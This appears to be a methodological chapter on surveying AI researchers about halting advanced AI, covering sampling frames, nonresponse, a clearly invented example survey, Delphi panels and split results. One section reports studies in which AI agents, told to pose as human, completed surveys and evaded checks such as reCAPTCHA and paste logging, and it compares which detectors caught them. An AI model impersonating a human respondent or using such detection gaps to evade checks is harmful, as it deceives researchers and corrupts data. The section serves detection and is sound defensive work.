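| Sampling frame | Authors at six leading AI venues in 2022 | Authors of papers in four AI categories on arXiv, 2020–2024 | US-based authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, 2023–2024 |
| People e-mailed | 20,066 | 99,516 | 7,933 |
| Payment | $50 | None | $25 |
| Respondents in the results | 2,778 | 4,260 | 1,013 |
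| Respondents as a share of people e-mailed | 13.8% | 4.3% | 12.8% |

The last row was calculated from the two above it because the published response rates are defined differently. Grace and colleagues report 15% for AI Impacts, excluding 1,607 e-mail addresses that didn't work. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for London, counting everyone who started the survey. Of those 7,595 people, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed only the finishers who had also ticked "yes" on a consent form.

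The AI Impacts team collected about 21,800 names from a year's publications and found addresses for 92% of them. It announced the survey in advance, offered $50 or an equivalent charity donation, and sent at least four reminders. The sampling frame has a clear boundary because anyone can check whether a person published at one of the six venues that year. Grace and colleagues describe a response rate of 15% as normal for a survey of this size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. Based on that analysis, they expected a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

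The London team started with arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The team found 165,226 authors and picked 99,516 of them at random. This pool is broader because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. A quarter of the respondents did not describe their job as mostly involving AI. Some addresses may have been four years old, and the team sent only two reminders, so the lack of payment is probably not the only reason for the low response rate.

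Pew Research Center used the broadest definition of an expert. The 21 conferences it used included academic meetings such as NeurIPS, but also the AI in Finance Summit and a conference on government policy and law. Pew says it wanted people with expertise in the business applications, social impacts and ethics of AI as well as technical subjects. Staff looked people up to check that they lived in the United States, and two questions at the start of the survey screened out 29 people who lived elsewhere or didn't work on AI.

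The choice of whom to ask affects the results. Among Pew Research Center's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States. About 28% of Pew's experts were women, judging by its separate figures for men, women and all experts, compared with 18% in London and around one in ten of the authors AI Impacts invited. If women had made up one in ten of Pew's experts, and men and women had still answered positively at the same rates, the overall share expecting a positive impact would have been about 5 percentage points higher.

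### People missing from the frames

None of the sampling frames starts from the staff of the companies building advanced AI. AI Impacts and the London team could reach these people only if they had published, which many engineers never do. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this problem to grow as companies, which have reasons to keep their work secret, take over more of AI research. Pew's frame included speakers at business conferences, who may sell or use AI without ever having trained a large model. It also excluded everyone outside the United States, including Google DeepMind's staff in London and Chinese companies' engineers in China.

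It's hard to say how their absence affects the results. In Pew's survey, 63% of experts in private companies and 55% of those in universities expected a positive impact. In the London survey, researchers in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks. But in AI Impacts' survey, industry and academia had the same median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment, 5%. "Industry" in these comparisons includes a bank's data scientists as well as the people training the most capable models, so the comparisons are weak evidence of what the second group thinks. To find out, an organiser has to ask respondents for more detail about their employer and recruit enough people from that group to report their answers separately.

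These employees know the newest systems best, and they often have a financial stake in them. That stake is a good reason to report their answers separately, but not to leave them out of the survey.

People who don't publish in English are missing too. AI Impacts' six venues publish in English. The London survey was available only in English, and everyone invited had published in English. China supplied 8% of its respondents and the United Kingdom, which has a much smaller AI industry, supplied 11%. Pew's survey was also in English.

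AI Impacts' results suggest that where experts studied could matter. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. But all the respondents had published at international venues, and researchers who publish only in Chinese may think differently.

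### What a 15% response leaves open

Even a perfect frame leaves the problem of people who don't reply. Let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents who say yes, and q the share of nonrespondents who would have said yes. Then

true share = r × p + (1 − r) × q

If 15% of the experts surveyed respond and half of them say yes, then 7.5% of the whole sample has said yes, and the views of the other 85% are unknown. If all the nonrespondents would have said no, the true share is 7.5%, and if all would have said yes, it is 92.5%. Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that the true share is somewhere in that range.

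This range is always 1 − r wide, where r is the response rate, however many people the organisers invite. Here that is 85 percentage points. With a 15% response rate, the organisers can't prove that a majority exists, because even if every respondent said yes, they would know only that at least 15% of the population agreed.

The usual margin of error does not reflect any of this. Pew Research Center used the standard formula to report a margin of 3.1 points for its 1,013 experts. But that formula assumes a random sample, and Pew wrote to everyone on its list whose address it could find. Pew says the results represent only the experts who responded.

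Few people would believe that all nonrespondents think alike, so the full range is too pessimistic. Milder assumptions narrow it a good deal:

| Assumption | True share, if 15% respond and half of them say yes |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5–92.5% |
| Nonrespondents differ from respondents by at most 20 points | 33–67% |
| Nonrespondents differ from respondents by at most 10 points | 41.5–58.5% |
| Neither side was more than twice as likely to reply as the other | 33–67% |
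| Neither side was more than 1.5 times as likely to reply as the other | 40–60% |

The last two rows are often easier to think about. If people who would say yes are twice as likely to reply as people who would say no, each yes represents half as many people as each no. An even split in the answers then means that only a third of the population would say yes. The organisers need to find evidence that one of these assumptions is reasonable.

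### Evidence that narrows the range

Payment raises the response rate. AI Impacts offered $50 to one pilot group of about 1,000 authors and nothing to another, and the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate. Pew ran a similar experiment with 400 experts before deciding to pay $25. Raising the rate from 15% to 25% would still leave the range 75 points wide. More importantly, payment attracts people who don't care about the subject. It may attract well-paid people less, which could help explain why AI Impacts heard from relatively few researchers in industry.

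*Neutral invitations* make people's opinions less likely to affect whether they reply. AI Impacts kept its invitation vague for this reason. Pew's first 600 invitations produced very few interviews, so it rewrote them to be more appealing and to stress the topic. This may have brought in more replies, but it would be risky for a poll on whether to halt advanced AI, because an invitation that mentions loss of control could attract people who are worried about it and put off those who find the idea silly.

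AI Impacts' invitation wasn't completely neutral, since it named some of the researchers and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. But AI Impacts says that different logos and affiliations produced similar response rates.

*Comparing early with late responders* takes little extra work, because the survey software records when people answer. People who reply only after several reminders would have been nonrespondents if the organisers had stopped sooner, so they may resemble those who never reply. If support for a halt were 60% among people who answered the first e-mail, 52% after the first reminder and 45% after the second, the organisers should suspect that nonrespondents support it even less. If support stayed level, they could be somewhat more confident in the result. Grace and colleagues report several checks for nonresponse bias but not this one. They have published their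 anonymised data, so outsiders may be able to make the comparison.

*Known traits of nonrespondents* give more direct evidence. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invited author, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

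These gaps matter only if the groups hold different opinions. Industry and academia gave the same median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, so the shortage of people from industry probably had little effect on that result. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but there were too few of them to change the overall results much. The shortage of people in Asia probably made the survey's forecasts slightly too late and its risk estimates slightly too low, which is the opposite of what critics suspect.

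Seniority had a small effect. Among all respondents, 58% thought an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI was at least 5% likely, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

Comparing traits such as these can't rule out bias among people who share them, for example if worried professors reply and unworried ones don't. To address this, AI Impacts relies on respondents' reported interest in the subject. It cites the unchanged median among people who had hardly thought about it, described earlier, and notes that only 10.3% had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

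One table in the paper seems to contradict this reassuring picture. In that table, 71% of people who had thought a lot or a great deal about those impacts gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little. If that were true, an excess of interested people could have raised the results considerably. But in another table, the median answer for the same outcome was 5% among people who had thought more about the subject. A group's median can't be 5% if 71% of its members answered above 10%, so either at least one table contains an error or the tables use different groups.

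Few people seem to have declined because of the questions themselves. Of the 3,270 who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, about 3% of the 15,681 people with working addresses who didn't take part. The other 97% never saw a question, though some may have deleted the e-mail because they recognised the organisers.

AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of nonrespondents might have declined because of their opinions. Grace considers that figure unlikely and says the effect on the results would be small anyway. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 10% of nonrespondents were sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest thought like the respondents, that share would fall to 53% and the median would stay at 5%. If 16% were sceptics, the share would drop just below half and the median would fall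 below 5%. So Grace is right that 10% would have only a small effect, but the margin is not large.

In the largest gap that AI Impacts found, people outside industry were between 1.5 and 2 times as likely to reply as people in industry, depending on how many of the invited authors worked in industry. This gives a rough idea of what is plausible for other surveys. If opinion affected replies that strongly, respondents could be evenly split even if the people invited were split by up to about two to one in either direction. The effect could be stronger still in a poll about halting advanced AI, because some of the people invited would be voting on their own jobs.

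## Running the survey: a worked design

This example uses an invented society, survey and results to show how the steps fit together. A learned society for AI researchers has to tell a parliamentary committee whether people in its field support a halt to advanced AI development. Its questionnaire uses the six rewritten questions, and it recruits from authors at the same six venues as AI Impacts.

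The society begins by writing down what it will report for each possible result under the two wordings it plans to test. If more than half of respondents choose a halt, conditional or permanent, under both wordings, it will tell the committee that most respondents supported a halt. If fewer than half do so under both, it will say that most did not. If the wordings give different majorities, it will report both figures without claiming a majority either way. It will speak only of respondents, because with most invitations unanswered it can't prove what the whole field thinks.

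Settling this early also helps in choosing what to cut if the survey runs too long. A committee considering a national law needs question 2, about a halt in one country, more than question 5, about machine successors, so question 5 can be cut.

### Testing, registering and randomising

In a think-aloud interview, a researcher reads each question and says whatever comes to mind while choosing an answer. The interviewer doesn't explain anything, but asks afterwards what the researcher took the main terms to mean. The society interviews ten people. Three assume that the "independent international panel of scientists" would include company employees, so the society adds "none of whom work for an AI company" and tests the new version on five more people.

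Interviews are worth the effort if they prevent the loss of a question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report on LEAP, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. They had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many people had misinterpreted it. Mistakes can also carry over into later surveys. One form of AI Impacts' question about high-level machine intelligence offered a period of 40 years, while its other questions offered 50. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

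The society then registers its analysis by publishing a dated plan before any data arrive, as AI Impacts did for its 2023 survey. The plan matters because cleaning the data involves many small choices, and an organiser who makes them after seeing the results can pick whichever suit her. Grace and colleagues excluded up to 1,356 of 17,793 answers about milestones (8%), mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell as the years passed. They also had to turn "never" into a number. In 2023 they used 100 million years, while in 2022 they had used the longest time any other respondent gave. They found that the exact number made no difference in 2023.

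In its plan, the society defines support for a halt as the share of people answering question 1, including those with no opinion, who choose either halt option. It specifies one main comparison, between the two wordings, and sets the closing date and the rules for excluding answers. The society will label any other findings "exploratory".

Half of the respondents read rules that begin "Nobody may build it", and the other half read about "a ban on building it". Each person sees the same wording in both policy questions, to avoid confusion. The software also randomizes whether the rules appear in reverse order and whether the forecasts come before the policy questions, which makes eight versions in total. The society can still use everyone's answers to compare the two wordings, because randomization spreads the other variations about evenly across both groups.

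### How many researchers to invite

The number of answers needed for each wording is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the levels of support expected under the two wordings. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%: if the wording made no difference, chance would produce a "significant" gap in only 5% of surveys. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that a real gap of the expected size has an 80% chance of showing up as significant.

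The society wants to detect a gap between 45% and 55%. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 answers per wording. Two wordings need 780 answers, which takes 5,200 invitations at a response rate of 15%.

| Gap to detect | Answers per wording | Answers in all | Invitations at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points (40% and 60%) | 95 | 190 | 1,270 |
| 10 points (45% and 55%) | 390 | 780 | 5,200 |
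| 5 points (47.5% and 52.5%) | 1,565 | 3,130 | 20,900 |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many answers. The sample in the last row is too large for this population, since AI Impacts had only 18,459 working addresses for authors at the six venues. Inviting all of them would bring in about 2,770 answers, enough to detect a gap of 5.3 points.

The 15% response rate counts only working addresses. In the AI Impacts survey, 8% of addresses did not work, so the society needs to draw about 5,650 at random to get 780 answers. At $50 a respondent, those answers cost $39,000. A third wording would require another 390 answers and 2,600 delivered invitations.

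The 390 respondents are enough to test whether wording affects the answers, but not whether it affects them more when the forecasts come first. That second test compares the wording effect in one half of the sample with the effect in the other, and detecting a 10-point difference between the two takes four times as many people.

### Invitations, anonymity and dropouts

AI Impacts closed its 2023 survey nine days after sending most of the invitations, so anyone on a two-week holiday could have missed it. The society sends an advance notice and four reminders, as AI Impacts did, but keeps its survey open for three weeks.

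Its invitation describes a 15-minute survey on "the future of AI and how to govern it" and doesn't mention a halt. *The sponsor's view* is harder to hide. The society has taken no position, but its president has signed an open letter for a pause, and opponents of a pause might delete an e-mail with her name on it, so a university survey centre sends the invitations.

Researchers may withhold a sponsor's name within limits. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which sets the American Association for Public Opinion Research's (AAPOR) standards for pollsters, prohibits false or misleading claims about a study's sponsor or purpose. If a participant asks for information that could bias the answers, researchers may reply that they can't reveal it. The society names itself and explains its decision on the last page of the survey, where respondents can still withdraw their answers.

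*Employees of AI companies* have reason to worry about who will see their answers. In LEAP, staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as everyone else. Murphy and colleagues don't show why. The cause might be pay, workload, company rules or fear of exposure, but fear is the only one an organiser can do something about.

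The survey centre needs to know who has replied to send reminders, so the society can't promise anonymity from the start, but it can promise confidentiality. The centre keeps names in a separate file from the answers, pays people through a separate form, and destroys the link between names and answers when the survey closes. Employees can ask to have their invitation sent to a private address, where their company can't read it.

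A combination of traits can identify someone even when no single trait does. The tables in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* list nine experts from leading AI companies and, separately, two experts from Africa. Neither number identifies anyone, but if a dataset gave each person's employer, region, gender and years of experience on the same line, a colleague could probably recognise some of the nine. AAPOR now expects researchers to consider what someone could work out from the released data using readily available AI tools. The society will ask for the type of employer but not its name, publish no results for groups of fewer than ten people, and keep written comments out of the public dataset.

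People who quit partway can bias a split ballot even when the wordings were assigned at random. Suppose 400 people get each wording and half of each group supports a halt. If the word "ban" annoys 40 opponents so much that they leave without answering, support in that group becomes 200 out of 360, or 56%. The wording then appears to have raised support by 6 points, even though no one changed their mind.

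In AI Impacts' surveys, 73% of respondents finished in 2022 and 95% in 2023. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 87 got past a set of arguments about AI safety and into the final third. If the arguments drove sceptics away, the answers before and after them come from different groups of people. The society puts its main question near the start, lets people skip any question they dislike, and will report how many quit under each wording.

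### Answers written by machines

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could complete an online survey and evade the standard checks. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants on each of seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people online too, agents made up between about 4% and 40% of participants, depending on the platform. But people filling in surveys at home for small payments may fail more often through carelessness than people in a room with a researcher, in which case the true shares are lower.

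Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, argue that what agents can do doesn't show how widely people use them. *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026) reports their main result, that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 platforms were likely AI-generated, with Amazon Mechanical Turk an outlier at about 16%. If the 12 samples were of similar size, Mechanical Turk alone would push the total above 1%, so the figure of under 1% may exclude it.

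Gordon works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants and built the checker used in the study, so the company has an interest in a reassuring answer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a test, the checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The AI surveys came from only five systems, so the result doesn't show how well the checker would detect others.

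The society invites known authors instead of recruiting strangers from a platform, and single-use links keep most strangers out. But nothing stops an invited researcher from giving the link to an agent and collecting $50, and few groups of people would find that easier to do. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agent set-ups complete a survey about AI 40 times each. The most expensive set-up cost $1.81 per survey, and three that ran on the team's own computer cost only the electricity.

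Every set-up failed at least one check, but no single check caught all of them reliably:

- Google's reCAPTCHA test flagged two commercial agents every time and missed three other set-ups completely.
- Logging of pasted text exposed two agents on every run and never caught the other seven.
- An invisible checkbox, which a person wouldn't see, caught every set-up at least once. The rate ranged from 3% of runs to 100%.
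- A question about AI use caught one agent in 40% of runs and the rest rarely or never. The agents had instructions to pose as human.

Written answers separated agents from people best. Rilla and colleagues converted the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and measured how far each agent's answers were from those of 3,242 people. All nine agents differed greatly from people on this measure, much more than in their timing or ratings. The agents gave their answers in January and February 2026 and had not been trained to imitate human ones, so newer or better-prepared agents may be harder to detect.

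The society therefore adds an open question, "What was the main reason for your choice?", along with the hidden checkbox and a log of pasted text. It will exclude a respondent only for failing at least two checks, because genuine respondents can fail one. A blind researcher might tick the hidden checkbox because a screen reader announced it, and many people draft text elsewhere and paste it in. Excluding people for failing a single test with a 2.4% error rate would remove about 19 of 800 genuine respondents.

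Respondents who form their own views may still ask a chatbot to write up their reasons. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes this "partial mediation" from "full delegation" to an agent, and notes that reported use of language models approaches one third in paid online tasks that involve a lot of writing. Polishing sentences with a chatbot is harmless for researchers working in a second language, but it does damage if the chatbot also suggests the reasons. The instructions therefore allow AI for grammar and ask respondents not to use it for anything else.

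Undetected agents would probably make the effect of wording look smaller. If 10% of answers came from agents that ignored the wording, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 9, and the society would need about 480 answers per wording instead of 390 to detect it.

### Letting experts exchange reasons

A single survey records what people think before anyone has argued with them. That keeps the answers independent, but respondents won't learn about good arguments they have overlooked.

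The Delphi method adds an exchange of views. Experts answer a first questionnaire and give their reasons. The organisers summarise both without names and send the summary back, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 such studies on the future of AI, published between 2014 and 2024. It lists the method's usual weaknesses as the time it takes and experts dropping out.

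When experts drop out between rounds, agreement can appear to grow even if nobody has changed their mind. For example, if 100 experts split 60 to 40 in the first round and 10 of the minority leave before the second, the majority grows from 60% to 67%.

Anonymity protects a junior researcher from having to contradict a famous one, but it doesn't remove the pressure to conform. Someone who sees that her estimate is ten times the median may lower it because she has learned something, or because she doesn't want to stand out. Organisers can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the median by showing a random half of the experts only the reasons for others' estimates, and the other half both the reasons and the median. If the second group's estimates converge more than the first's, the extra convergence comes from seeing the median. It may still be sensible, since other experts'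 estimates are evidence too.

A Delphi study suits the forecasts about control and enforcement better than the choice of a rule. People who want different futures can understand each other fully and still disagree, and a method for reaching consensus tends to hide this. The policy Delphi, a variant Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, is designed to produce the strongest opposing positions instead, which would serve a parliamentary committee better.

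LEAP surveys the same experts every month, asking five or six forecasting questions each time. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They give written reasons for their forecasts, and the institute awards prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Experts who complete every survey earn up to $2,000 a year.

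Surveying the same people again makes change much easier to detect. If ρ is the correlation between a person's answers in two surveys, a panel needs only about (1 − ρ) times as many people as each of two surveys of different people. With ρ at 0.8, 78 panel members are enough to detect a 10-point shift that would otherwise require 390 people in each survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first use of this advantage, when LEAP's eighth survey repeated a question from its first.

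The accuracy prizes use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. One such rule penalises a forecast q by (1 − q)² if the event happens and by q² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is smallest when q is 0.3. The prizes can't work for a question about what humanity should do, because no event will settle it.

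They may even encourage conformity on some questions. The institute settles certain forecasts by polling the panel, for instance on what share of panelists will agree in 2030 that AI has a particular weakness. An expert who thinks her colleagues are wrong should then predict that they will give the wrong answer. Her forecast is honest, but it reflects her view of the panel rather than her view of AI.

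LEAP's other weakness is the commitment it requires. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second months, then by 4%. People with ties to effective altruism, broadly defined, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to correct for this, the overall results hardly changed. Paying 339 experts for a full year would also be expensive, at $678,000, or about 17 times the society's budget for respondents.

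The society chooses the single survey for a decision due next spring. After the survey, it invites 40 respondents, 20 who chose a halt and 20 who didn't, to a two-round policy Delphi. It will report their reasons separately and will not revise the survey percentages after the discussion.

### What the published report must contain

AAPOR revised its disclosure rules in June 2026 and added a requirement on the use of AI. The list below combines some of the items that researchers must publish along with their results.

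| AAPOR asks for | What the society publishes |
|---|---|
| Sponsor, original funder and who did the work | The society paid from its own funds, and a university centre ran the survey |
| Exact questions, instructions and any context that could influence answers | All eight versions, with the definition screen |
| Population and sampling method | Authors at six venues in one year, with a random draw from the list |
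| Recruitment and payment | The invitation, the reminders and the $50 |
| Mode, language and dates | Online, in English, 1–21 March |
| Number of answers and their precision | Counts for each wording, with margins of error |
| Weighting | None, stated explicitly |
| Quality checks | Tests for AI agents and duplicates, and how many people they excluded |
| Use of AI in collecting or processing data | Tasks done by AI and how people checked them, or a statement that there were none |
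| Limitations | Nonresponse above all |

Researchers who survey volunteers rather than a random sample may report a margin of error only if they explain and validate the statistical model behind it. AI-generated answers don't count as responses from participants, and AAPOR doesn't allow researchers to call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey".

Researchers can wait to disclose some facts until someone asks, and then have 30 days to provide them. These facts include the size of each subgroup and the records needed to calculate a response rate. The society publishes them at once, because readers can hardly judge an expert survey without them. It will also release the data with identifying details removed, which AAPOR expects within a year.

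A paragraph for the committee might then read as follows. All the results are invented.

Between 1 and 21 March, 801 AI researchers told us which rule they would prefer for advanced AI if every country with a major AI industry adopted it. We had invited a random sample of authors at six leading venues, and 15% of the 5,214 with working addresses replied. Support for a halt was 55% (221 of 402) when the rules began "Nobody may build it" and 46% (184 of 399) when they mentioned a "ban", a gap of 9 points (95% interval: 2 to 16). Because support depended on the wording, we claim no majority either way. Across both wordings, 321 people chose a halt until scientists find that people can control the technology, 84 a permanent halt, 298 legal safety requirements and 52 no special restrictions. Another 18 proposed a different rule and 28 had no opinion. We excluded nine further replies that failed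 two or more checks for AI agents, and including them would not change the gap. The margin of error for the whole sample is 3.5 points, but it does not cover the views of the 85% who did not reply. The society paid for the survey. The full questions, the registered plan and the counts for each version are in the appendix.

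## Interpreting a split result

The invented society found 55% support for a halt under one wording and 46% under the other. The votes de Garis held usually ended between 40/60 and 60/40. Chance alone can produce much of this pattern, so results this close to even are weak grounds for large conclusions.

Suppose a population is exactly evenly divided and an organiser polls random samples from it:

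| People voting | 95% of results fall between | Chance of a 60/40 split or a wider one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32% and 68% | 36% |
| 100 | 40% and 60% | 6% |
| 400 | 45% and 55% | under 0.1% |

If about 30 people voted at each of de Garis's talks, chance would have produced a split of 60/40 or wider more than a third of the time, and could explain his range of results without any real difference between audiences. With 100 voters, a split that wide would occasionally happen by chance. With 400, it almost never would, so he would have had good reason to think that some audiences leaned towards the Cosmists and others towards the Terrans. Readers can't tell whether his audiences really differed without knowing how many people voted at each talk.

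Comparing the audiences with the highest and lowest shares of yes votes can make chance differences look meaningful. Over 20 talks with 100 voters each, those shares would typically be about 19 points apart, even if every audience came from the same evenly divided population. A lecturer who notices afterwards that the highest share came from engineers and the lowest from philosophers hasn't learned much about either group. He should plan the comparison in advance and combine the votes from several talks to each group.

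These figures assume random samples, but people often come to a talk with friends or colleagues who think as they do, which makes results vary more from hall to hall. If ρ is the correlation between the opinions of two people in the same hall, this clustering multiplies the variance of the result by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 100 voters and a ρ of only 0.02, the variance roughly triples and the 95% range widens from 40–60% to 33–67%, so a 60/40 split would be unremarkable.

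### What can lie behind 50/50

Even when the population really is evenly divided, at least four situations could produce the result. Each needs a different follow-up question.

| What lies behind the split | What to ask next | Answers that point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation: two camps hold firm, opposite views | How strongly do you hold your view? | Most people on both sides say "very strongly" |
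| Ambivalence: each person sees strong reasons both ways | What is the best argument against your vote, and how strong is it? | Most people name a serious argument and call it strong |
| Weak opinions: people make up an answer on the spot | The same question again, a month later | Many people switch, in both directions |
| Different questions: people read different things into the words | What would change your mind? | People who voted the same way name unrelated conditions |

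The classic evidence for weak opinions comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse reported in 1964 that, on a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

A simple model turns this into an estimate. Suppose a share s of people have firm opinions and always repeat them, while the rest toss a coin each time. The share who give the same answer twice is then

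s + (1 − s)/2

If 13 in 20 people repeat their answer, and those without a firm view choose at random between two options, then about 30% have a firm view. By the same calculation, if 80 of 100 voters on advanced AI repeat their answer a month later, about 60 of them had a firm view. The estimate will be too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. If nearly all the switches go in one direction, opinion has probably changed, perhaps because of something in the news.

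In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered another explanation for unstable answers. They argued that most people hold a mix of considerations, many of them conflicting, and answer according to whichever are on their mind. On this view, a person who switches isn't necessarily indifferent. She may care a great deal about advanced AI, but have been thinking about unemployment in March and about new medicines in April. The organiser can't distinguish her from someone who answered at random just by repeating the interview, and so also needs to ask about the arguments on the other side. Question 6 of the rewritten questionnaire does this with two ratings, which are easy to count.

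Experts can also interpret the same words differently. O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers whether AGI is inevitable without defining AGI, and they warn that the answers depend on how each respondent understood the term. Asking what would change people's minds reveals such differences. Among people who vote to build advanced AI, one might change her mind if tests showed that the machines resist being switched off, another if rival countries signed a treaty and obeyed it, and a third under no conditions. Their votes seem to rest, respectively, on a forecast about control, a doubt that a halt would work, and a value judgement.

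An audience usually includes some people of each kind. A lecturer with five minutes to spare can have everyone write down their vote, how strongly they feel about it and the best argument against it. Writing is better than a show of hands because people who have just taken a side in public may not want to admit doubts.

### Torn experts or two camps

Two studies of AI experts seem to contradict each other. O'Donovan and colleagues report that a 2025 article by Luye Bao and two colleagues classed 40.9% of AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. Field found two viewpoints that same year, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

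Bao's (2022) dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, appears to describe the same survey as the article, since both had 2,352 respondents and a response rate of 8%. In March and April 2022, she contacted 29,655 authors of AI papers at US institutions and asked them how likely AI was to have various consequences. She analyzed eight. The benefits were a stronger economy, greater national security, better health and help against terrorism. The risks were more inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and job losses.

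Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The researcher chooses how many groups to use, partly by comparing how well models with different numbers of groups fit the data, and then names the groups.

| Group | Benefits and risks they expect | Dissertation (2022) | Article (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | Both high | 41% | 40.9% |
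| Supportive | High benefits, low risks | 23% | 20.6% |
| Sceptical | Low benefits, high risks | 21% | 9.5% |
| Ambiguous | Both in the middle | 9% | 28.8% |
| Indifferent | Both low | 6% | 0.2% |

The ambivalent share is nearly the same in both versions, but the sceptical share is less than half as large in the article as in the dissertation, and the ambiguous share is three times as large. If both versions analyse the same scientists' answers, the difference must come from the method. The dissertation reduced each answer to three levels before sorting people, while O'Donovan and colleagues describe the article's method as latent profile analysis, which usually uses the full scale.

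Figures for the American public vary even more. The dissertation classed 29% of US adults as ambivalent, and the article classed 21.2% that way. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 US adults by their answers to nine other questions and labelled only 10.6% ambivalent. So anyone reporting that "41% of AI scientists are ambivalent" should also list the questions used to classify them.

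People can also expect both benefits and harms without being torn. A scientist may be sure that AI will improve health and put people out of work, and equally sure that the benefits outweigh the harms. Bao notes that researchers can measure ambivalence either by comparing separate ratings of good and bad, as she did, or by asking people whether they feel conflicted. The second method would come closer to measuring what de Garis noticed in his audiences.

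Even so, her groups seem to share some views rather than form two opposed camps. She asked the scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that advancing AI quickly is more important than protecting society from its unknown risks. The supportive group averaged 2.7, the ambivalent group 2.3 and the sceptical group 1.8, all below the midpoint. The ambivalent scientists agreed about as much as the supportive ones that regulation may slow important science (3.3 and 3.4). They also agreed nearly as much as the sceptical ones that AI will have unintended consequences (4.4 and 4.6).

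Field used a much smaller sample. He e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves.

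This shows that certain beliefs tend to go together, but not that the experts fall into separate groups. Height and weight are strongly correlated, yet people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one, because most are in between. Finding out whether experts form two camps requires looking at how their answers are distributed.

The standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around their average, can partly test whether the experts form two opposing camps. On a scale from 1 to 5, it would be 2 if half the experts chose 1 and half chose 5, about 1.4 if they spread evenly over all five answers, and 1 if half chose 2 and half chose 4. For Field's nine statements, it ranges from 1.03 to 1.32, which rules out two equal camps at the extremes but not two milder ones.

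At least about a fifth of the experts must have chosen the middle answer for the statement about tools without goals, given the share who agreed (37%), the average (3.06) and the standard deviation (1.07). By the same calculation, it is possible that nobody chose the middle answer for the statement about switching AI off. Experts may therefore be more sharply divided about switching AI off than about whether AI will have goals.

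The widest gaps in Field's results are between AI safety researchers and everyone else. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the off-switch statement, compared with 2.93 for academics, while academics and industry staff differed by less than half a point on every statement. But the safety group probably had only seven people, since all nine of its averages are multiples of 1/7 to within rounding. Field also recruited most of the group through a single fellowship.

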